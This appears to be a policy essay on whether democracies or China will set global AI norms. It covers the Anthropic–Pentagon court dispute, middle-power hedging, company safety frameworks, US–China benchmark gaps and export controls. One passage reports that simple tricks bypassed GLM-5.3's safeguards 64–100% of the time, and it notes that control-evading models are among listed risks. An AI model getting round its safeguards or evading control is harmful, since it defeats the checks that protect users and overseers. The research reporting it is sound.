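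Regnier defended "sovereign legislation", and Helberg objected to the "extraterritorial reach" of foreign laws. Both claimed the right to make rules at home without foreign interference, which is very close to what China asks for. A third government can use either argument. If Brussels urges it to protect job applicants from biased software, it can reply that the world's leading AI power considers such laws a mistake. Governments join a norm cascade partly to look respectable, and they feel less pressure to join when respectable states disagree.

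### Is a norm against regulation a liberal norm?

Vance's defenders could say yes, drawing on a long tradition in which liberals have often feared the state more than private business. A government that can license a model can control what it produces, much as governments once used printing licences to control books. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's high ranking of American policy on free expression supports this view. The libertarian magazine Reason makes a similar argument in *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026). It criticises Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, as a cartel that might shut out smaller competitors, but says that limits chosen by companies could be far better than waiting for regulators to impose them.

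The other answer is that liberalism protects individuals from anyone with power over them. If an algorithm wrongly denies someone a loan or a job, that person needs a right that a court will enforce, and usually a law has to create it. On this view, a government that declines to regulate leaves the stronger party free to do as it likes. Weak legislation also doesn't necessarily restrain the executive, because officials can fall back on old powers written for other purposes. The Washington Examiner calls the action against Mythos rushed, opaque and legally dubious, and notes that the government used narrow export-control powers to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accuses the administration of cutting back protections against even the most serious AI threats while punishing one company that would not cooperate.

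The second answer seems to describe current American policy better. A norm against regulation can be liberal if it also restrains the executive, so that officials can't do by order what legislators chose not to do by statute. But any government, including China's, can accept a norm that only bars foreigners and international bodies from interfering, so it would be odd to count the spread of such a norm as a victory for liberal democracy.

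### A test at home: Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The contract terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every military AI contract permit "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

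Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws and banned military contractors from doing any business with it. This account comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Officials also worried that Claude might fail them during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses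 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive mission abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro. A Pentagon official wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

The company's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the contract limits and could not see how the Pentagon used its model.

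On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found the wider campaign against Anthropic unlawful. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

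Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law's broader definition of supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He did not think Anthropic meant any harm, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On free speech, he disagreed with Lin, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

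Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and receiving a designation. Kevin Frazier also thinks the majority misread Congress, and argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling.

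Both rulings can be in force at once. Lin's decision blocked the government-wide ban and the order that cut Anthropic off from all military contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), while the appeals ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. On October 13 Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

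Foreign governments could reasonably draw opposite lessons from this dispute. A company sued the President's administration, made it produce its evidence and won in one court, so to that extent American courts still constrain the government over AI. But the administration treated the company's refusal to help with mass surveillance of Americans as a threat to national security, and the appeals court has so far allowed it to. American diplomats who criticise Chinese surveillance can expect others to cite this in reply. The diplomats can answer that the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, but that answer is weaker if Amodei is right that the law has not caught up with AI.

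The dispute also weakens the American route's premise that whoever builds the best model sets the terms, because Anthropic built the model and the US government would not accept the company's terms. A clear statute on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could have settled much of the argument in advance. European law offers little help with these uses, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence.

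## The case that neither group will prevail

There are three main reasons to doubt that most governments will end up following either China's or the democracies' lead on AI norms. Smaller powers might bargain between the American and Chinese camps and write some of the rules themselves. So many bodies might deal with AI that none can impose its norms on the rest. Or companies might set the working rules, with governments following. The first and third reasons partly conflict, since smaller powers have less to bargain over if companies make the rules.

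### States that bargain between the camps

A hedging state works with both camps to avoid depending on either. It usually wants chips, models and investment, and it can get all of these without changing anyone's norms. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that some hedging states can also change norms, through "structural brokerage".

The theory starts from the fact that nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large model produces a particular output. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without knowing exactly how the medicines work. Whoever runs procedures that others trust gains authority. The United States and China cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises,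 so a third country with technical skill and ties to both could promote its own procedures while certifying systems and translating between the two sets of rules.

Tran describes three approaches: South Korea delays, Singapore picks different partners for different tasks, and India tries to change the subject of the debate. South Korea is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix factories there, although the Trump administration signalled in 2025 that it might revoke them. Singapore has built a governance framework that connects OECD principles, international technical standards and Southeast Asian data rules. When India hosted the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion from precaution and security towards development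 and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

India came closest to influencing norms, but China and the G77 wanted that language too, so it might well have appeared anyway. South Korea won exceptions to American rules without changing the rules. Tran describes no case in which Washington and Beijing relied on a broker to verify anything, although this is the most distinctive step in the theory. Tran also acknowledges that the three cases do not add up to a full causal account. Even successful brokerage would not necessarily mean that neither group had prevailed, because a broker can belong to one of them. South Korea is a liberal democracy, Förster counted Singapore among her decent societies, and the democracy indexes disagree about India.

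Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, make a more modest case for the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Only Singapore and the Philippines had joined Pax Silica by September 2026. Malaysia, which does 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, has said its neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Indonesia offers land and electricity, and will host a data centre with 170,000 Nvidia processors. But Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers and produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year, and Wong and colleagues concede that hedging matters far less to Cambodia and Laos than building basic capacity. Nearly all of this concerns access to technology rather than norms, except that Singapore's approach to data centres has become a reference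 point for "responsible" infrastructure.

Hedging may also be getting harder. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, but American officials have drafted a letter telling partners that they can't belong to conflicting initiatives. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, partly because they lack a framework of their own. These economies have some bargaining power because American technology companies depend on their chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips. Yet even Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool enough capacity to keep their choices open, a much smaller ambition than setting global rules. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral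 coalitions*, similarly thinks middle powers can gain influence through small partnerships built on complementary strengths.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), by contrast, calls deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent strategy for many of these states. The American scholar Jennifer Lind argues that only those two countries have the full range of capabilities that make a great power. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Strategic Choices for Middle Powers Navigating U.S.-China Competition* points out that, if she is right, other states can diversify their trade but cannot put off choosing a security partner forever.

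### Many bodies and no hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, with none in charge of the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would be governed this way rather than by a single world agency. The prediction has held up so far. A study by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (summarised in Guey, Bougault and colleagues, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, 2026) coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour.

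A government that dislikes one body's norm can usually find another that suits it better. If it finds the Council of Europe's treaty too demanding, it can endorse UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and cite that as proof of its good intentions. No court can tell it which text takes priority. Governments that dislike all the existing bodies can found a new one, as China did. On this argument, every norm will continue to face alternatives, whichever countries have the best models.

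But one group's ideas can dominate even without a hierarchy, for example if most bodies borrow from the same text. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Schmitt, which found that the emerging AI regime was forming around the mostly democratic OECD.

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, think a second centre of AI governance is forming. They scored fifteen AI instruments and institutions by adding up each one's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel scored 0, and the planned WAICO scored +2. Only WAICO and China's 2023 governance initiative were open to every state, leaned clearly towards sovereignty and development, and did not base their agendas on human rights.

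This shows that China found an unoccupied position, but not that other states will adopt its norms. Guey and colleagues wrote a month before WAICO was founded, so they scored its stated plans against the negotiated texts of working institutions. They also had not tested whether other coders would give the same scores. On their separate scale of institutional machinery, which counts features such as a budget and voting rules, WAICO scored one out of five.

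The argument is also weakest for the uses of AI that worry governments most, because the regime complex describes them less well. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the description to commercial AI, where standards bodies, regulators and company ethics boards overlap. For military AI and chip controls, it instead describes opposed security blocs that are not trying to solve a shared problem.

### Companies write first and legislators follow

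Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks the most important divide may be between public and private power. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Most governments outside the EU have hesitated to legislate for fear of losing business. He says users would benefit from restraint but can't force it on companies, which have the leverage but no interest in limiting their own profits.

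The best evidence that governments follow companies comes from frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). California's law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires every large frontier developer to publish one. Developers decide much of what they commit to, but according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the law makes those commitments binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

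California's legislators acknowledged that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily as "an industry best practice", a finding quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, and finds that the modest American bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators in California and New York dropped proposals for compulsory outside evaluation.

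This passes the counterfactual test better than most claims about AI norms, because the legislators named their source. Still, the companies weren't acting alone. Twenty of them signed safety commitments around a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and over half of the 12 frameworks followed in 2025. CSIS describes the process as coevolution. Governments also add requirements that companies did not volunteer. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, although the auditor will check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

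Governments can also overrule companies when they want to badly enough, so companies write the working rules for frontier AI largely because governments have let them. Chesterman observes that only China has successfully broken up its technology companies, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that split Alibaba into six. The American government needed only an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

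### Is each side borrowing from the other?

A related argument is that each group influences the other. Liberal governments are adopting state direction of technology, while non-liberal ones are adopting the vocabulary of safety and ethics. Norms would then converge on a mixture that neither group set out to spread.

Governments on both sides are moving in these directions. American officials have agreements to test models from five leading developers before release, and the White House briefly considered making such reviews compulsory. South Korea and Japan support national AI developers, and the EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for giant data centres. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the dangers listed in SB 53, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade control, "directly parallel" those in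 a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee.

It is much harder to show who copied whom. The White House considered compulsory reviews after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. That would alarm a government regardless of China's industrial policy. Chinese and Californian officials could have arrived at similar lists by reading the same scientists, and the Chinese and American governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Officials can also use the same words for different norms. TC260 produced the training-data standard that makes developers filter out political content, so when Chinese officials call a model safe, they may mean partly that it won't embarrass the government.

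Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, provide better evidence about where rules come from. They looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Nearly four in five of the responsible institutions existed before they took on AI oversight. Independent checks on AI, where they exist, tend to come from a country's own financial supervision or data protection law.

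The EU's category of high-risk uses has spread within this group, though no other government has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. These governments generally seem to take their topics from international texts but devise most of their enforcement themselves. That supports the view that neither group will prevail, at least for domestic law.

### How the other two positions reply

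Someone who expects liberal democracies to prevail could argue that much of this is liberal influence working through intermediaries. All three of Tran's brokers have joined Pax Silica, and the companies with the most influential safety frameworks are mostly American. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), California and the federal government are the two jurisdictions most able to bind frontier developers. This argument is fairly strong for frontier safety, where American legislators could tighten the rules. It is weaker for Pax Silica, because a government can join a supply-chain coalition without accepting any liberal norm.

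Someone who expects China to prevail can argue that China has asked for a world in which each government picks its own rules and suppliers. Malaysia's policy of buying from both sides fits China's statement that no country should have to take sides. But Wong and colleagues point out that Southeast Asian states have long looked for a middle path between the two powers. If Malaysia would have stayed neutral anyway, China has gained an outcome it likes without influencing norms.

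### Six questions of fact

Much of the disagreement between the three positions comes down to six factual questions. The table shows which answers would favour each.

| Question | Favours liberal democracies | Favours non-liberal states | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads frontier development? | American companies, by a lasting margin | Chinese companies catch up or overtake | Several suppliers are good enough for buyers to switch between them |
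| Do export controls preserve a lead? | Yes, and allies tolerate them | No, and they drive buyers to China | Only briefly, while other states build alternatives |
| Does adopting a model spread its developer's norms? | Yes, and most users choose American models | Yes, and most users choose Chinese models | No, because users adapt models to their own purposes |
| Who writes technical standards? | Experts and agencies from democracies | Chinese companies and officials | Companies, with little direction from any government |
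| Whose laws spread? | European or American ones | Chinese rules on content and data | Nobody's, because governments build on their own institutions |
| Which bodies do states join? | Democratic clubs, whose commitments they follow | WAICO, which becomes their main forum | Several at once, with none able to bind them |

The answer to the third question affects how much the first two matter. If people can use a model without absorbing its developer's norms, a technological lead gives a government influence mainly through its power to cut off supply. Membership lists need particular care because they show which camp a country belongs to, not what type of government it has.

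## Which states lead frontier AI development

American companies lead frontier development, and Chinese companies are their only serious challengers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model to reach the top of its general capability index since 2023 came from the United States. Analysts estimate that China is between about two and ten months behind. The estimates differ mainly because analysts test different abilities and count from different dates.

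### How to measure a lead in months

Evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs. To compute a lag, an analyst takes the trailing model's score, finds when the leader first released a model that scored at least as well, and counts the months since then.

Suppose a leading company releases models in January, April and July, and a trailing company releases one in August. An evaluator tests all four models on maths problems that are on the internet and on programming tasks that it keeps secret.

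| Model | Public maths test | Secret programming test |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, 1 January | 60% | 40% |
| Leader, 1 April | 75% | 55% |
| Leader, 1 July | 85% | 70% |
| Trailing company, 1 August | 85% | 40% |

The same trailing model can correctly be described as one, four or seven months behind, depending on how the evaluator uses the tests. It matches the leader's July model on the maths test, which puts it one month behind. On the programming test it matches only the leader's January model, so it is seven months behind. If the evaluator averages the two tests, the trailing model scores 62.5%. The leader first passed that level in April, with 65%, so the lag is four months.

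The measured lag also depends on the end date the analyst chooses. If the trailing company releases nothing more before November, its lag on the maths test grows from one month to four, even though its model is as good as it was in August.

### What the newest estimates find

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models on sale, and one of the smallest. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind the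 closed models.

The United States therefore leads overall but is about three months behind China in open-weight models.

In *Prediction*, Dborin averaged 18 benchmarks instead of relying on one index and found that the gap had stayed flat at just under five months. Dborin also discussed a trend line, popular on social media in June, that projected open-weight models would catch up completely on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement.

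The gap is larger on cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The leading closed models scored 171. GLM-5.3's score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April, so in October it was six to seven months behind. Measured from GLM-5.3's announcement in mid-August, the lag would be four or five months. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

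*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures the gap by release dates. It puts two Chinese models from the first half of 2026 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Import AI (2026), the gap was smallest on 70 tests of narrow skills and wider when a model had to carry out a long attack by itself.

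The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May, from its own tests, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and maths, with equal weight for each. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results. It assumed that a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and a better chance on easier tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times better.

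Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched an American model from the previous December in general ability, a lag of six months. On cybersecurity it matched one from February, a lag of four months. Epoch found the opposite pattern, with open-weight models doing worse on cybersecurity than in general, so the area where they lag most depends on the model and the tests.

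The reception of Kimi K3 in July shows how much a model's standing can depend on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see on a website. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed a week later. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Asked to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control, while the American models did so about 20 times. Both results can be right, since K3 may well be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at hacking, but the coding result alone could not justify the claim that China had erased America's lead.

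On Epoch's general index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch finds a smaller gap between open and closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts it at four months, or eight points, for the first part of 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found the previous October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 4.4 months, based on how long a task a model can complete. The comparison by country overlaps with the comparison of open and closed models because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two cover different periods and sets of models.

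Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In May 2023 the American lead was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, though Stanford's earlier figure was lower. These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the scale used. Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind the leading model and scores 8% below it on the index that Raschka used, but on another scale the same three months could be 2% or 20%.

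### Why analysts disagree, and in which direction they err

Developers often have better models than the ones they sell, and outsiders can date only the models they can see. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that this makes the gap look smaller than it is. That is true only if American developers hold back more than Chinese ones, which seems likely. For example, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, so a comparison limited to models on general sale would not credit the United States with that model's abilities until the public could buy a similar one.

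Release dates can misstate the American lead even when no company is hiding anything. If American companies finish a model and then spend months testing it before release, their lead looks shorter than it was. Delays by Chinese companies make it look longer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so counting from the publication of the weights, as Raschka does, can add up to eleven days to the measured lag.

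Training for particular benchmarks probably matters more. A developer can train a model on public tests, or on problems very like them, and raise its scores without improving it much in other ways. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests, some of which were secret, before seeing the results. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on a public maths competition, but on CAISI's own programming test it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

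CAISI belongs to one of the governments competing in AI, but other sources have found the same pattern. Across the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed models tend to be sturdier and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

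The models may also tie in maths because every good model gets nearly full marks, so the test can no longer separate them. This too makes the gap look smaller, until somebody writes a harder test. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different tests for different generations of models. It finds that open models have more than once nearly caught up with one generation of closed models just as the next arrived.

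Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the hardest of these biases to judge. It is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, distillation might explain why K3 did so well on some tests and so badly on others.

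If the distillation accusations are true, benchmark scores overstate what Chinese developers could do without American models to learn from, and so understate the gap in research ability. The scores don't necessarily overstate how useful the models are to customers. dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test of ten hacking scenarios in which Z.ai's GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly copied. Imitation alone would not normally produce that result, so either Z.ai added something of its own or the allegation is wrong. American companies are now trying to prevent distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that these efforts, combined with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

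A few errors understate China's ability. For instance, open-weight models sometimes run on badly configured servers and score lower than they should. On balance, though, the biases make China look closer than it is. About half a year is a better guess for the gap in general ability than Raschka's three months, and the gap is probably longer for unfamiliar or lengthy tasks.

A six-month lag also represents a larger difference in ability than it used to. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in late 2024, and the top score on Epoch's general index has since risen by 14 points a year. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. If China stays six months behind, the gap would be about 7 points at the newer rate, compared with 3 at the older one.

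### Compute, energy, researchers and money

The United States leads by much more in computing power than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that Epoch worked mainly from customs records, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Import records alone would miss smuggled chips and chips that China makes for itself, so China's true share may be somewhat higher. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78%.

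China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls. It has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres that were running or under construction in July, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

Electricity is more evenly divided. ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that American data centres used between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones used about 140. The AI Index rates China ahead on energy infrastructure, so China could probably power more chips than it can get.

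China has a strong claim to lead in research output, if not in frontier models. It accounts for 23.2% of the world's AI publications and 69.7% of AI patents in the AI Index, and 41% of the top papers according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). The AI Index also counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. Patents and papers are poor guides to who can build the best model, partly because leading companies keep their most valuable methods secret. A bigger worry for the United States is that the number of AI specialists moving there has fallen by 89%, according to The Next Web. The country still has many researchers, many of whom arrived earlier, but a fall that large would weaken it over time.

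Comparisons of investment need the most care. By Stanford's count, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is more than Stanford's total for all of China, so the total must leave out much of large companies' internal spending. It also leaves out most state support, which the House committees say includes investment funds and subsidised compute. The real ratio is surely below 23 to 1, but it is still large, since Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

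Europe and the Gulf states are far behind the United States and China. By Epoch's figures, all countries other than those two together account for about 18% of new compute. The EU's offer of up to €10 billion for giant data centres is less than 2% of what those four American companies plan to spend this year. Those companies still depend on European chipmaking machines, however. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and capital, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) considers them as possible hosts for American-designed data centres.

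Gulf data centres are hard to classify because the UAE and Saudi Arabia are closed autocracies, but the chips that American companies install there add to the American camp's computing power. The liberal democracies' lead at the frontier rests on the United States alone, and if it ceased to be a liberal democracy, the other democracies could not replace it.

The United States leads by only about six months despite having seven times as much new compute. Lambert finds it surprising that closed developers did not pull further ahead in late 2025, given how much more they could spend on training and research. Part of the explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. A developer that knows something is possible can skip many failed experiments, and can learn from published papers and rival products as well as from distillation. If so, American companies can keep a small lead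 for years.

### Does leading in capability mean leading in norms?

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, China draws level with or overtakes the United States, and authoritarian governments set the norms. The company sells frontier models and would benefit from policies that slow its Chinese competitors, but many people without that interest share its view. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, expects technology partnerships to draw undecided states "more closely into the U.S. orbit".

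A technical lead gives a country influence over norms only if other countries need the best model, as the American route assumes, rather than just a good one. The leading government must also attach a norm to the technology, which is hard when its own companies disagree with it. Users must then keep following the norm after a competitor offers them the same ability without it.

A six-month lead makes that last condition hard to meet. Norms usually take years to spread, and by then a Chinese developer will have released an open-weight model that can do whatever the American model could. The United States would have to keep offering newer models. It has done this since 2023, so a defender of Anthropic's view could fairly say that which country leads matters more than the size of its lead at any one moment.

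The release of GLM-5.3 supports the claim. No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. It had the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, so it was the first developer that had to decide how to release such a model responsibly. Four months later, Z.ai had GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Chinese developers compete by releasing their models openly and quickly, so even a short delay was a real concession.

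Z.ai might have paused before release anyway, since a powerful hacking tool threatens Chinese networks as much as American ones. It also adopted only part of the American practice. As *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, OpenAI and Anthropic still make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai gave vetted partners two weeks of early access and then let everybody download the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a direct competitor, but their result fits the rest of the evidence. The norm of pausing before release may have reached China, but clearly without the norm of controlling who gets the model.

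The case against the claim comes from the United States. Two House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies could buy the world's best models from American suppliers. The committees found that businesses chose Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good, and that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance.

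The committees' report shows that the first condition often fails, because many customers don't need the best model. If American companies will settle for a model that is a few months behind, a ministry in a poorer country has even less reason to pay more for an American one, or to accept political conditions to get it. The committees wanted to raise the alarm, and their report doesn't show that any of these companies adopted Chinese norms along with the Chinese models.

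## What export controls do to the balance

The American lead in computing power is partly the result of government policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what Chinese companies can buy, from AI chips to the machines that make them, and it increasingly expects other countries to help enforce the restrictions. These controls could increase American influence over AI norms by slowing Chinese developers, but they could also reduce it if affected governments come to resent the rules.

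### What the United States controls, and how

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the U.S. export control system. The controls cover advanced AI chips, the fast memory those chips use, computers that contain them, and many of the machines used to make chips.

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to BIS for a licence, and officials from other departments, including Defense and State, review the application. The result depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant has an exceptional reason, while under "case-by-case review" it considers the particular buyer, quantity and use. BIS can therefore let many more chips into China by changing the review policy, without removing any chips from the controlled list, as it decided to do in January 2026.

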